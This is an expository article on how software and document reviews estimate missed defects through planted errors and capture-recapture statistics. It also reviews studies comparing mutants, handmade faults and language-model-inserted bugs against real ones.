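# Estimating the errors a review misses: planted defects and capture-recapture

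## Why the number of errors found does not show how many were missed

In a review, people examine a piece of work, such as a program, a design document or a report, to find its errors before anyone relies on it. Software engineers call the formal version an inspection. Several people read the same document and note its errors, and the author corrects the errors they found. The number of errors that remain is usually more important than the number found, but the reviewers' list does not show it. Software engineers have tried to estimate that number since the early 1970s, mostly in two ways. They put known errors into the work and count how many the reviewers catch, or they have reviewers work separately and compare their lists, much as biologists estimate the size of an animal population by trapping it twice.

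A defect is an error in a piece of work that a correct review should flag. A reviewer is the person, AI model or automatic tool that examines the work (older papers write "inspector"). The detection rate, also called recall or inspection effectiveness, is the share of the defects present that a review finds. Residual defects are those still in the work after the review. An escaped defect is a residual defect that is found later, in use or in another check. A false alarm is something reported as a defect that is not one.

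### One number, two unknowns

A review that finds ten defects in a design document could be a good review of fair work or a poor review of bad work. Suppose one document contains 12 defects and another contains 50, and reviewers find 10 in each. They have found 83% of the defects in the first document and missed 2, but found only 20% in the second and missed 40.

If N is the number of defects present, d the detection rate and F the number found, then

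F = N × d.

A review shows the number of defects found, F, but not the total number, N, or the fraction detected, d. These are related by F = d × N, which has two unknowns, so F alone cannot determine either. The number of defects missed is N − F, or F × (1 − d) / d, so calculating it from F requires knowing d. If a review finds ten defects, it missed ten at a detection rate of 50% and ninety at a rate of 10%.

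Tracking the count F over time does not solve this problem. If the next review of similar work finds five defects instead of ten, the authors may have made half as many errors, or the reviewers may have caught half as large a share of them. F also has to include only real defects, so someone has to check the reports for false alarms. If three of the ten reports are false alarms, F is seven.

Even with a reliable figure for d, an estimate from a single review would be uncertain, because what reviewers notice depends partly on luck. Suppose a document has 20 defects and a reviewer has a 50% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. In about three reviews out of four, the reviewer will find between 8 and 12 defects, and someone who knows the 50% rate and doubles the count will estimate between 16 and 24. In the remaining quarter of reviews, the estimate will be further off. These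 errors are still tolerable compared with those that could come from not knowing d at all.

### Borrowing a detection rate

One could perhaps take d from other people's experience. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) says that software inspections catch, on average, only 57% of the defects in code and design documents. It cites the literature review in *Using Simulation to Build Inspection Efficiency Benchmarks for Development Projects* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997), where the 57% is less certain than the later citation suggests.

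Briand and colleagues used a simulation to estimate how much money inspections save, and took its range of plausible detection rates from published reports. The lowest usable figure became the minimum, an average of figures in between became the "most likely" value, and the highest became the maximum. This gave 19%, 57% and 70% for code inspections, and 25%, 57% and 84% for design inspections. The 57% for design inspections is the midpoint of only two figures, 54% from one large real-time software project and an industry mean from another author. The 57% therefore summarizes a handful of reports about people reading software documents before 1997, and is not a general detection rate for reviews.

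A more awkward problem with published detection rates is that calculating d requires N, the number the rates are supposed to help estimate. Briand and colleagues acknowledge that N is hard to measure in practice, and that one common substitute is the number of defects found by the time all checking has finished. One of the reports they collected concerns a Cobol program at the insurer Aetna. After six months of use, 46 defects were known, of which inspections had found 38, so the report gives a detection rate of 82%. But the 46 includes only defects that had been found. If the program held ten more that nobody had yet run into (an invented number), the true rate was 38 out of 56, or 68%. Because defects that are never found are left out of the total, rates of this kind tend to be too high. Selective publication would also raise published rates, since companies with disappointing inspections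 had less reason to write about them. The benchmark study tests its results for this possibility.

Even if a team uses these figures, they are not much help in deciding whether to look again. For a code inspection that found ten defects, a rate of 57% implies that seven or eight remain, the minimum of 19% implies about 43, and the maximum of 70% implies about four. The highest estimate is about ten times the lowest.

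### Deciding whether to review again

The number of missed defects matters in practice when deciding whether to hold a second review. A second review here means a fresh search for defects that the first one missed, not a check that the author made the agreed corrections. Few organizations seem to have had a settled procedure for ordering one, and the usual policy was to fix what the first review found and move on. El-Emam and Laitenberger describe a survey at Hewlett-Packard in which over half of the respondents had never reviewed anything a second time. They also report that modules at AT&T went ahead without a second review although the inspection data indicated that one was needed.

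*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) describes four approaches for teams that do want to decide. The simplest is to ask the people who took part, which works better than one might expect. In *The Application of Subjective Estimates of Effectiveness to Controlling Software Inspections* (El Emam, Laitenberger and Harbich, 1999), 30 professional engineers at Bosch Telecom inspected program code, ten to each of three modules, and then said what percentage of the defects they thought they had found. An engineer who has found 15 defects and believes that this is 75% of them is in effect estimating a total of 20. The researchers knew the true totals because they had planted the defects. The median relative error, which is the estimated number minus the true number, divided by the true number, was zero.

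A median of zero means that the engineers as a group leaned neither way, but individual estimates varied widely. The middle half ran from 25% too low to 21% too high, and one engineer, who normally wrote software for a different platform, badly underrated his or her own work and so produced a very large overestimate. An error in the estimated total can be a proportionally larger error in the number of defects missed. If a hypothetical document holds 20 defects and the reviewer has found 10, an estimate that is 25% too low puts the total at 15, and the reviewer reports five remaining defects when there are ten.

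The engineers at Bosch also had no deadline depending on their answers. El Emam and colleagues note that a team behind schedule may be tempted to exaggerate how much it has found so that the document can pass. They suggest holding estimators accountable for the quality of what they let through, which might help. But an outsider still can't inspect the reasoning behind an intuitive percentage, so El Emam and colleagues recommend using opinion as a starting point rather than as the sole basis for the decision.

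The second approach compares the count with a historical average. If reviewers usually find ten defects in a document of this kind, a count of thirty suggests a bad document and a count of two suggests a bad review, and the team looks again in either case. Reviewers found ten defects in each of the two documents above, so both pass, even though one still has forty defects in it. An excellent document with only two defects goes back for a second review even if its reviewers found both. As Briand and colleagues note, the comparison is reliable only when the density of defects is roughly constant from one document to the next. A team that could rely on this would already know N approximately and would have little need for the comparison.

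Thresholds per unit of size refine the same idea. The team sets a lower and an upper limit on the number of defects found per page or per thousand lines of code. A count below the lower limit suggests a careless review, and a count above the upper limit suggests a poor document. Dividing F by the number of pages corrects for length but still does not separate N from d. Reviewers who know the lower limit can also stop reading closely once they have found enough defects to meet it. Both historical averages and thresholds require records of earlier reviews, which a team may not have.

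A cruder rule, which needs no records, is to assume that about as many defects remain per page as the reviewers found. This amounts to setting d at 50% for every document and every team. El Emam and colleagues attribute the rule to the software consultants Gilb and Graham and report no systematic evidence for it.

The remaining approach is to estimate N for this document from the results of this review, then subtract the number of defects the reviewers found. It is the only one of the four that tries to supply the second equation without relying on a feeling or a norm. However, it depends on assumptions about how reviewers find defects, and these may be false. Vander Wiel and Votta (1993), in *Assessing software designs using capture-recapture methods*, observed that assumptions made for counting wildlife do not match the way design reviews work. Briand and colleagues found that the estimates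 tend to be too low, especially with fewer than four reviewers, which makes it seem that the review missed fewer defects than it did.

### Two ways to get a second equation

Planting defects lets us measure d on a set whose true size is known. Someone puts, say, twenty known defects into the document without telling the reviewers where they are. If the reviewers find ten of them, they have presumably found about half of the real defects too. This estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the planted defects are as hard to find as the real ones.

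Detection rates can also be estimated without planted defects, by comparing what two reviewers find independently. Both read the same document without talking to each other. The share of the second reviewer's defects that the first reviewer also found estimates the first reviewer's detection rate, with the second reviewer's list standing in for the planted defects. If the two lists are largely the same, there is probably little left to find, but if they barely overlap, each reviewer has probably found only a small part of what is there. This assumes that the defects on the second reviewer's list are no easier for the first reviewer to find than any others.

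The second idea, capture-recapture, came from biology. Researchers trap some animals, mark them, release them and trap again. The share of marked animals in the second catch is an estimate of the fraction of the population caught the first time. In 1949 Chandra Sekar and Deming applied the same reasoning to birth and death rates, using separate registration systems in place of trapping days.

Planting has a more practical origin in air-defence radar. Operators had to watch screens for hours for events that almost never occurred, so the system fed them artificial ones to keep them alert. Since the system controlled those events, it could also measure how many each operator noticed. At the start of the 1970s Gerald Weinberg, a writer on the psychology of programming, proposed planting errors in programmers' code, chiefly to train and motivate the programmers. In 1972 Harlan Mills of IBM proposed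 adding artificial defects to a program before testing and estimating the total number of defects from the proportions of artificial and real ones that testers found. He used the biologists' formula, with planted defects in place of marked animals.

Basin dropped the planted defects a year later, according to Briand and colleagues, though others cite a technical report of his from 1972. He used two testers and treated every defect the first one found as marked. Mills and Basin both dealt with testing, where people run a program and watch it fail. Researchers at Bell Labs extended the method to inspections, where people read, and Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues (2004) date this to 1992 in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*. The inspectors at Bell Labs searched design documents separately before they met, and the researchers estimated the total number of defects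 from the overlap between their lists.

Nobody knew how many defects those documents contained, so the researchers asked the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible. The inspectors thought they did. This is weak support because the inspectors' judgment was also an estimate. Controlled tests on documents with a known number of defects began in the mid-1990s, and by the time of their survey, Ahrefors and colleagues reported that such tests made up most of the software engineering research on the method. They thought the field lacked experience of using the method in real projects.

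The same question now arises for AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks, such as writing code or drafting reports, with little supervision. Agents can produce more work than people have time to read closely, and AI systems now do part of the reviewing. These changes make the simpler ways of deciding whether to review the work again less reliable. The participants' opinion is a poor guide if none of them has read the work carefully. A historical average is reliable only if authors and reviewers stay roughly the same, and an organization that replaces the model behind both can change N and d at once.

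## Planting known defects and computing the estimate

Richards (1974), in *Computer Software*, gave a detailed account of the method of planting defects that Mills had proposed for program testing. The arithmetic is the same when people read a document. For a review, the steps are these:

1. One person, who will not act as a reviewer, puts S defects into a copy of the document and records where each one is.
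2. The reviewers search the copy and list the defects they find. They may know that some are planted, but not which.
3. The person with the record strikes out false alarms and sorts the rest into s planted defects and n real ones.
4. The same person removes all S planted defects, including those the reviewers missed, and the author corrects the n real ones.

The record matters as much in the last step as in the third, because a planted defect that nobody removes becomes a real one.

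Suppose every defect, planted or real, has the same chance d of being found. The reviewers should then find about S × d of the planted defects and N × d of the real ones. The share of planted defects found, s/S, is an estimate of d, and so is n/N. Setting the two equal gives

N = n × S / s.

Suppose someone plants 20 defects and the reviewers find 14 of them, or 70%. They also find 42 real defects. The estimated total is 42 × 20 / 14 = 60 real defects, so the reviewers missed about 18.

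The formula also works when some defects are harder to find than others, provided that the planted defects have the same mix of difficulty as the real ones. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a 1977 theoretical study by the Polytechnic Institute of New York for the US Air Force, gives an example. A program contains 1,900 real defects and 100 planted ones, and in both groups 60% are easy to find, 30% medium and 10% hard. A tester finds 40% of the easy defects, a sixth of the medium ones and none of the hard ones. The tester has then found 29 planted defects and 551 real ones, so the estimate is 551 × 100 / 29 = 1,900, which is correct even though none of the hard defects were found. The right mix is difficult to achieve because, as Richards pointed out, whoever plants the defects does not know what the real ones are like.

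### How many planted defects a team needs

Fourteen out of twenty is a small sample. If the reviewers had noticed one more planted defect, the estimate would have been 56, and with one fewer it would have been 65. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for the uncertainty of a proportion, puts a range on the detection rate. With p = s/S and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

[p + z²/2S ± z√(p(1 − p)/S + z²/4S²)] / (1 + z²/S).

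For 14 out of 20 this gives about 48% to 85%. Dividing the 42 real defects found by each limit gives a total of 49 to 87, so the reviewers may have missed between 7 and 45 defects. A team that would accept ten remaining defects but not thirty cannot tell from this range whether the number remaining is acceptable.

The table shows what happens with other numbers of planted defects if the reviewers again find 70% of them and 42 real defects.

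| Planted | Planted defects found | 95% interval for the detection rate | Estimated total | Estimated number missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 40% to 89% | 47 to 106 | 5 to 64 |
| 20 | 14 | 48% to 85% | 49 to 87 | 7 to 45 |
| 50 | 35 | 56% to 81% | 52 to 75 | 10 to 33 |
| 100 | 70 | 60% to 78% | 54 to 70 | 12 to 28 |

Even with 100 planted defects in a document that has about 60 of its own, the upper end of the interval for the number missed is more than twice the lower end. Halving the interval's width requires roughly four times as many planted defects.

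A poor review needs more planted defects than a good one. If reviewers find only 4 of 20 planted defects and 12 real ones, the estimated total is again 60, but the interval for the detection rate now gives a range of 29 to 149. The precision depends mostly on how many planted defects the reviewers find, and a team can't know this number when it decides how many to plant.

Chance also affects how many real defects the reviewers notice. When the numbers are not too small, the standard error of the estimate (roughly, its typical distance from the truth) is about

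N × √[(1 − d)/d × (1/S + 1/N)].

In the example, the standard error is about 10 defects. Planting more defects reduces only the 1/S term, so even an unlimited number would leave a standard error of about 5. Planting many times more defects than the document already has therefore improves the estimate little.

The Polytechnic Institute adapted this kind of calculation for planning tests. The team guesses how many defects there are, chooses an error it can accept, and determines how many defects to plant and how many to find. For a program thought to have about 150 defects, including the planted ones, the number planted times the number found must be about 2,000 to give a typical error of 30. The team could plant 45 defects and test until it had found about 45 in total, planted or real. It would expect about 13 of those to be planted. Since about 105 of the 150 defects are real, a typical error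 of 30 is nearly 30% of the number the team wants to know.

### An interval that includes both kinds of luck

The Wilson interval allows for luck in finding the planted defects but takes the 42 real ones as given. Richards's account has a model that covers both. The document contains N + S defects and the reviewers find n + s of them. If all the defects are equally easy to find, every possible set of n + s defects is equally likely to be the set they found. The probability that exactly s of these are planted is then

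P(s) = C(S, s) × C(N, n) / C(N + S, n + s),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways of choosing b things out of a. This is the hypergeometric distribution, which also describes drawing coloured balls from an urn without putting them back. The detection rate does not appear in it, so there is no need to estimate d separately. The value of N that makes the observed result most likely is nS/s, rounded down to a whole number, which is the same answer as simple proportion gives.

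The model can also test a claim about N. In one of Richards's examples, a program has 100 planted defects and someone supposes that it has 50 real ones. Testers find 15 defects, of which only 5 are planted. If there were 50 real defects, about two thirds of the finds should be planted, and the chance of seeing five or fewer is about 1%, so 50 is probably too low. The simple formula gives an estimate of 200.

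Richards calculated that 1% with an approximation, and he warned that the usual approximations work well only when testers have found a small share of the defects. Teams want to find nearly all of them, so the approximations are least reliable where the method would be most useful. Duran and Wiorkowski showed how to obtain correct confidence limits for Mills's method in *Capture-Recapture Sampling for Estimating Software Error Content* (1981). They covered tests with a sample size fixed in advance and sequential tests, in which the results determine when to stop. Their estimates need only the total numbers of planted and real defects found, not the times at which testers found them, according to *Estimating the Number of Faults* (Lloyd, Yip and Chan, 1999).

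Trying each value of N in turn gives the limits for the worked example. A value stays in the interval if it gives at least a 2.5% chance of finding 14 or more planted defects among the 56 found, and at least a 2.5% chance of 14 or fewer. The values that pass run from 46 to 97, so the reviewers missed between 4 and 55 defects. This range is wider than the Wilson interval's 7 to 45, and it still assumes that planted and real defects are equally easy to find.

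Work on the method often omitted intervals like this. Isoda (1995), in *A criticism on the capture-and-recapture method for software reliability assurance*, complained that most writers calculated a single number by simple proportion and ignored its error. A best guess of 18 is not enough for a team deciding when to stop testing, because the team needs to be confident that the number of remaining bugs is below some limit.

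### When the formula breaks down

If the reviewers find none of the planted defects, s is zero and the formula divides by zero. The Polytechnic Institute arbitrarily counted the zero as one half. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that reviewers find 5 real defects but none of the 20 planted ones. Under the Institute's rule, the estimated total is 2 × 20 × 5 = 200 defects, including the 20 planted ones, which leaves 180 real defects.

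The same study also examines a corrected estimate that never divides by zero. For planted defects it reduces to

N = n × (S + 1) / (s + 1),

and it gives 105 for the same review. The large gap between 180 and 105 reflects the choice of rule and nothing about the document. All that the result really supports is a lower limit. Finding none of 20 suggests a detection rate below about 14%, and 5 real defects found at that rate imply a total of at least 36. There is no upper limit.

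More generally, the correction removes a bias. The simple formula's estimates are somewhat too high on average, because finding one planted defect too few raises the estimate more than finding one too many lowers it. In one of the Institute's cases, a program has 270 defects, 60 of them planted, and testers find 60 of the 270. The simple formula gives an average total of 284 with a typical error of about 67, while the corrected formula gives an average of 270 with a typical error of 60. Below about 50 defects in all, the simple formula has the smaller typical error despite its bias. In the worked example, the corrected estimate is 59 instead of 60, so the choice of formula hardly matters.

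The opposite failure, which is easier to overlook, occurs when the reviewers find no real defects. Then n is zero and both formulas give a total of zero, however badly the reviewers did on the planted defects. If they find 2 of 20 planted defects and no real ones, for example, the estimate is that the document has no real defects. But if it had 20 and the reviewers had a 10% chance of finding each, they would find none in about one review out of eight.

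A perfect score on the planted defects causes a similar problem. When s equals S, the simple formula gives N = n, which implies that the reviewers missed nothing. Yet a reviewer with a detection rate of 85% has about a 5% chance of finding all of 19 planted defects. If that reviewer also found 42 real defects, about seven more could remain.

### Mills's confidence statement

Mills had a separate procedure for judging a claim that a program has few or no defects. The team first asserts that it has at most K real defects, then plants S more, then tests until it has found every planted one. If more than K real defects have turned up by then, the assertion is false. If not, the team accepts it with a confidence of

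S / (S + K + 1).

The formula comes from the false claim that is hardest to catch, in which the program has K + 1 real defects, one more than the team asserted. The program then has S + K + 1 defects in total, and if all are equally easy to find, testers are equally likely to find them in any order. Testing stops when they find the last planted defect, so they fail to reject the false claim only if at least one real defect remains, which happens when the last defect in the whole order is a real one. The probability of this is (K + 1)/(S + K + 1). Otherwise, the testers find all K + 1 real defects and reject the claim. If the program has more than K + 1 real defects, they are even more likely to reject it.

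If the claim is that there are no real defects, K is zero and the confidence is S/(S + 1). Nineteen planted defects give 19/20, or 95%. Pfleeger (1998), in *Software Quality*, calculates that 10 give 91% and that a contract requiring 98% would need 49. Claiming at most K real defects with 95% confidence takes 19 × (K + 1) planted defects, so a team claiming at most five would have to plant 114 and find them all.

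Mills also suggested charting the estimate and the number of real defects found as testing proceeds. In Richards's example, the team claims there are at most four real defects and plants eight, which gives a confidence of 62%. The testers find all eight planted defects and three real ones, so the claim stands. The estimate rose to six after the seventh discovery, above the limit of four, then fell to three by the end.

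Richards describes 95% confidence as the probability that the procedure will reject a false claim, and the derivation supports this reading. Pfleeger describes it as a probability of 0.95 that the software has no faults. The two probabilities can differ a lot. Suppose that 20 of 200 programs have no real defects, the other 180 have exactly one, and each program has 19 planted defects. The procedure passes all 20 programs with no real defects and about 9 of the others, so about 69% of the programs that pass are free of real defects. The probability that a particular program is free of real defects also depends on how common such programs were before the test, which the formula doesn't include.

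The statement depends even more than the estimate does on planted and real defects being equally easy to find. Suppose one real defect is left, and at any moment the testers are half as likely to find it as to find any given planted defect. With 19 planted defects, the chance of catching a false claim of zero drops from 95% to about 80%. The procedure also assumes that nobody introduces new defects while fixing those already found.

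Having to find every planted defect is another difficulty. Testers can keep running a program until the last one turns up, but reviewers may never see it, even after reading a document carefully. Richards gives a version that stops once the testers have found a number j, chosen beforehand, of the planted defects. For K = 0 its confidence is j/(S + 1), because a single real defect is equally likely to fall into any of the S + 1 places before, between and after the planted ones. Stopping after finding 18 of 19 planted defects therefore gives 90% confidence. For other values of K the confidence is C(S, j − 1)/C(S + K + 1, K + j), provided that no more than K real defects have appeared.

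Isoda thought the method could not work in the final phase of testing, because the easy bugs have gone by then and it is very difficult to plant enough bugs equivalent to those that remain. He also concluded that the method overstates how many bugs testers must find before they can stop.

### Planting compared with other ways of estimating

Planting also takes effort, since someone has to write the defects and the reviewers spend time finding them. Lloyd and colleagues compared three designs to see when that effort is worthwhile in software testing. In a removal design, testers correct each fault when they find it and record only the time of discovery. The estimate depends on how quickly discoveries slow down. In a recapture design, testers also leave a counter at each corrected fault to record how often the program would have run into it again. This gives them known faults to compare with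 and, unlike comparing two reviewers' lists, doesn't require a second person. The third design adds planted faults to either of the others.

Lloyd and colleagues then compared the precision of the designs for the same number of detections. Every detection counted equally, whether the fault was planted or real, new or already known. When testing had found only a small share of the faults, planting a few greatly improved the precision. The gain shrank as testing went on, and it vanished once testers had found about 70% of the faults in the removal design and about 60% in the recapture design. At that point, the information from planted faults only offset the detections used to find them. They concluded that once testing finds roughly two thirds of the faults, planting brings no benefit and plain removal is better than recapture.

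In their simulations, removal often failed without planted faults. The simulated program had 400 faults, and testing continued only long enough to find about 18% of them. With nothing planted, 54% of 500 simulated tests gave no finite estimate, because discoveries did not appear to be slowing down. With 40 planted faults, 32% gave no finite estimate. With 200, half the number of real faults, Lloyd and colleagues report no such failures, but the standard error was about 75 faults, which is still large for a total of 400.

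The two-thirds figure should not be applied directly to reviews. It depends on the assumptions that all detections cost the same, which Lloyd and colleagues say may not be reasonable, and that all faults are equally likely to be found. A reader's list of defects also lacks both the failure times that the removal design uses and the repeated encounters that the recapture design counts, so a reviewer working alone has neither kind of data, even after finding most of the defects.

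## Whether planted defects are as hard to find as real ones

The planting formula assumes that reviewers find the same share of planted defects as of real ones. Suppose instead that they find a share d_p of the planted defects and a share d_r of the real ones. They then find about S × d_p planted defects and N × d_r real ones, and as the numbers grow the estimate n × S / s approaches

N × d_r / d_p.

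Suppose a document has 100 real defects, and reviewers find 90% of the planted defects but only 45% of the real ones. They find 45 real defects, so the estimated total is 45 / 0.9 = 50. The team concludes that 5 defects remain when there are 55.

The results of the review don't reveal this mistake, because a document with 50 real defects, all as easy to find as the planted ones, would produce the same counts. Planting more defects makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct it.

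In this example the estimated total is half the true one, but the estimated number missed is one eleventh of the true number. This difference matters most for good reviews. If reviewers find 95% of the planted defects and 90% of the real ones, the estimated total is only about 5% too low, but for every 100 real defects the team expects fewer than 5 to remain when 10 do. Planted defects that are too hard to find make the estimates too high. If the rates in the first example were swapped, the team would estimate 200 defects and believe that 110 remained, when there were 10.

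A team that knew the ratio d_r / d_p could correct the estimate by dividing it by that ratio. But to measure the ratio, the team would need documents whose real defects it already knew. In practice, it has to plant defects that resemble real ones and hope they are about as hard to find.

### Writing defects by hand

An experienced person can plant almost any kind of defect, including a missing requirement or a passage based on a plausible misreading of a requirement, but it is harder to judge how difficult each defect will be to find. John Musa, Anthony Iannino and Kazuhira Okumoto raised this objection in their 1987 textbook *Software Reliability*. They thought that testers generally find artificial faults much more easily than a program's own, and that the method therefore usually underestimates the total.

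Handmade defects can also be too hard to find. In *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005) examined the Siemens suite, seven small C programs long used to compare testing methods. Ten people, mostly working independently, had written faults for these programs and tried to make them realistic. Andrews and colleagues compared these faults with mutants, faulty versions that a tool produces by making small changes to the code. For each program, they drew 5,000 random sets of 100 test cases. On average, the sets detected 90% to 99% of the mutants but only 63% to 93% of the handmade faults, depending on the program.

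The seven programs had no real faults to compare with, but an eighth did. Space, a program of about 5,900 lines from the European Space Agency, had 38 faults that people had corrected during testing and use. An average real fault in Space made 14% of the available test cases fail, compared with 3.5% for an average handmade fault in the other programs. The comparison is imperfect because Space is much larger than the others. But its mutants were harder to detect than those of most of the small programs, so better tests are unlikely to explain the difference.

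The handmade faults were hard to detect largely because of how they were selected. The researchers who built the Siemens suite discarded about 38% of the faults first proposed because too many test cases detected them, and another 18% because they were too hard to detect. The suite is therefore little help in judging how hard unscreened handmade defects are to find. But it shows that a team can't assume its handmade defects are too easy, especially if it has thrown out the ones that looked obvious.

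### Putting back old defects

A team can also put back defects that it corrected earlier. People actually made these errors, so they can include omissions and misread requirements. But somebody also found them, so a collection drawn from earlier reviews will contain few defects of the kind that reviews miss. Planting these defects will make the next review look better than it is.

Escaped defects are a better source of defects to plant. *Persistent Software Errors* (Glass, 1981) analysed problem reports from large software projects to see which errors survived until late in development or into use. Most were omitted logic, meaning the code was less complex than the problem required. A team that wants to know what its reviews miss should probably plant many defects of this kind, and its own records of escaped defects would supply examples.

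Old defects are often hard to put back because the surrounding code or text has usually changed. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (Morovati et al., 2025) could reproduce only 52% of the deep-learning faults in curated collections. The faults that can be reproduced may not be typical of all the faults. Reviewers who worked on the project may also remember the old defects, which would make them easier to find.

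### Changing the code mechanically

Mutation is the easiest way to plant defects in code. Andrews and colleagues used four kinds of change: altering a whole-number constant, replacing an operator with a similar one, reversing a condition, and deleting a statement. A tool can apply such rules thousands of times. Another team can also repeat the procedure exactly, which it can't do when the defects depend on someone's judgment.

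Mutation rules can imitate slips, which are common. DeMillo and Mathur classified the errors that Donald Knuth had recorded in his typesetting program TeX, and found that the simple errors that mutation imitates made up a significant percentage. Omissions are harder to imitate. If a rule deletes a statement, the rest of the program still depends on it, so a reader may notice a variable that is used but never set. When a programmer never thought of a requirement, the code contains no such clue. A programmer who misreads a requirement may also write several functions, with their comments and tests, that all agree with the misreading, while an ordinary mutant conflicts with the correct code around it. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) adds that standard mutation rules may produce too many simple arithmetic and logic bugs and too few errors in algorithms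 and data structures.

Knight and Ammann (1985), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Simple Methods for Seeding Program Errors*, directly tested the assumptions behind planting errors. They took 17 Pascal programs that different programmers had written independently to do the same job, and made 408 versions with one planted error each. They measured how hard an error was to find by the mean time to failure, which is the average time a version ran before the error made it fail.

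A later summary, *An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique*, reports results for three assumptions. The experiment supported the first, that planted errors are about as hard to find as the programs' own, in the sense that both groups included errors of any degree of difficulty. The second, that all errors of one type are equally hard to find, was false. The third, that errors do not interfere with one another, was also false, because a planted error occasionally corrected one of the program's own.

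The support for the first assumption is weaker than it sounds. It shows that planted errors are not always easy to find, since simple methods can produce some very hard ones. But the planting formula requires planted and real errors to have the same average detection rate, and two groups can cover the same range of difficulty with very different averages. The failure of the second assumption matters less, because the formula allows for unequal difficulty if planted and real errors have the same mix of it. All these results concern running programs, and an error that rarely causes a failure may be obvious to someone reading the code.

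The best evidence for mutation comes from the program Space, where the random sets of test cases detected on average 75% of the mutants and 77% of the real faults. If the mutants had been used as planted defects, these averages would have overestimated the total number of real faults by about 3%.

Estimates from individual sets of tests were less accurate. The sets detected between 53% and 97% of the real faults, but between 65% and 82% of the mutants. The estimated number of real faults would therefore have been at least 18% too high for the set that found 97% of them, and at least 18% too low for the set that found 53%. Some of this variation is luck, since there were only 38 real faults. The mutants and the real faults also both lacked the hardest cases. Andrews and colleagues excluded mutants that no test case detected, assuming that these changes made no difference to the program, and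 the real faults were ones that people had already found.

### Ranking methods and counting defects

Andrews and colleagues wanted to know whether researchers could use mutants to evaluate testing methods. Planted defects can be quite unrealistic and still be useful for that purpose. Suppose method A detects 90% of mutants and 60% of real defects, and method B detects 80% and 50% (again, invented numbers). Comparing the methods on mutants ranks them correctly. But a team that used the mutants to estimate the total number of real defects would get a figure a third too low with method A and even further off with method B.

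Evidence that mutants work for ranking therefore doesn't show that they work for counting. Even for ranking, the results conflict. *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018) reviews studies for and against using mutants in place of real faults. The earliest found that mutants and real faults produced similar errors and failures. However, Patterson and colleagues compared four ways of ordering tests so that faults show up early, and concluded that mutants may not be an effective substitute. One possible reason is that mutants are spread more evenly through a program than real faults, which reduces the advantage of a method that happens to search the right places.

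Security testing is a more extreme case. Fuzzers are tools that feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs to make it crash. Researchers have often compared them on programs with automatically inserted bugs. Bundt and colleagues, in *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2021), ran eight fuzzers on 20 such programs, which also contained 50 real, publicly reported bugs. No fuzzer found any of the real bugs. The inserted bugs were closer to the parts of the program that fuzzers reach easily. Bugs from newer insertion tools were harder to find than those from older tools, but still much easier than the real ones. Because the fuzzers found no real bugs, the planting formula estimates the total number of real bugs as zero.

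*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) makes an unusually direct comparison of planted and real defects in reviews, where nobody runs the code. Twelve AI models read short modules of Verilog, a language for describing circuits, and judged whether each module met its specification. For each of 42 designs, there was one version with a small planted change and another with a real bug that a language model had made while trying to write the design. The reviewers missed the real bug in 28 of 504 reviews and the planted one in only 9 of 504.

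The detection rates are 94% for real bugs and 98% for mutants. A team that used the mutants to estimate the total number of real bugs would be only about 4% too low, but its estimate of the number missed would be less than a third of the true number. Mahmud suggests that a mutant changes one visible symbol, while a language model's own bug sits in code that the model generated to look right.

The comparison has some weaknesses. The 504 verdicts come from 12 models judging the same 42 designs, so a few difficult designs could account for much of the gap. The gap did go in the same direction for ten of the models. A model also got credit for rejecting a faulty module even if it gave the wrong reason, and these models rejected more than a fifth of the correct modules.

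Mahmud also found that six designs in the larger collection of 120 had been counted as having real bugs but failed their tests only because of how the simulator handled timing and starting values. These six accounted for half of the bugs that the reviewers seemed to miss, and Mahmud removed them before making the comparison. Leaving them in would have made real bugs look harder to find than they are. Any study that compares planted and real defects can make this mistake, because real defects, unlike planted ones, often lack a reliable record.

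Mutants can still help a team decide whether to review again. If the team has good reason to think that its planted defects are easier to find than the real ones, it can treat its estimate of missed defects as a rough minimum. A high score on easy planted defects is much less informative than a low one, but reviewers who find only half of them have probably missed more than half of the real defects.

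### Asking a language model to insert defects

A language model can in principle insert defects that mutation can't. It can remove a requirement along with every trace of it, or rewrite several functions to follow the same misreading. In practice, the realism of its defects varies widely. *BuggyMLE* (2026), a benchmark of machine-learning code with model-inserted bugs, includes realism ratings from 1 to 5. Bugs with the lowest rating are open sabotage, with made-up comments to justify it. Those in the middle use real techniques in the wrong place, such as shuffling a model's inputs without shuffling the labels, and a careful review should catch them. The most realistic bugs resemble honest mistakes, such as a constant shared by two modules that silently changes a threshold in one of them.

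Language models asked to plant bugs sometimes make them too simple or return the program unchanged. In *Diff-Based Code Corruption using LLMs for Large-Scale Bugfix Benchmarking*, Szalontai, Verebics and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid both problems by having the model write each bug as a list of changes to a correct program, which produced 12,629 faulty Python programs. Thirteen open-weight models repaired fewer of these than of the faulty programs in older benchmarks, so the new bugs are harder to repair. That does not establish that they are as hard to notice as real ones, because a request to repair a program already reveals that something is wrong with it.

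Looking real is not enough either, because two bugs can look equally natural once a reader has seen them and still differ greatly in how likely the reader is to notice them. In *SWE-Synth* (2025), 11 people with Python experience labelled bugs as real or synthetic. They were right 55% of the time, little better than guessing, and took more than half of the synthetic bugs for real ones. That realism would help to stop reviewers from recognizing planted defects, but the participants were shown the bugs, so the study didn't measure how hard they were to find.

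*Tricky²* (2026) comes close to a ready-made procedure for planting defects. It started from programs that already contained human-written bugs and had two OpenAI models add exactly one new bug to a program while keeping the existing ones. The models had to choose the bug from a fixed classification and record its class and exact position. The resulting program contains both real and planted defects, with a record of which is which. The planted ones are still deliberate, though, and the researchers hope to add faults that language models make naturally as collections of them become available.

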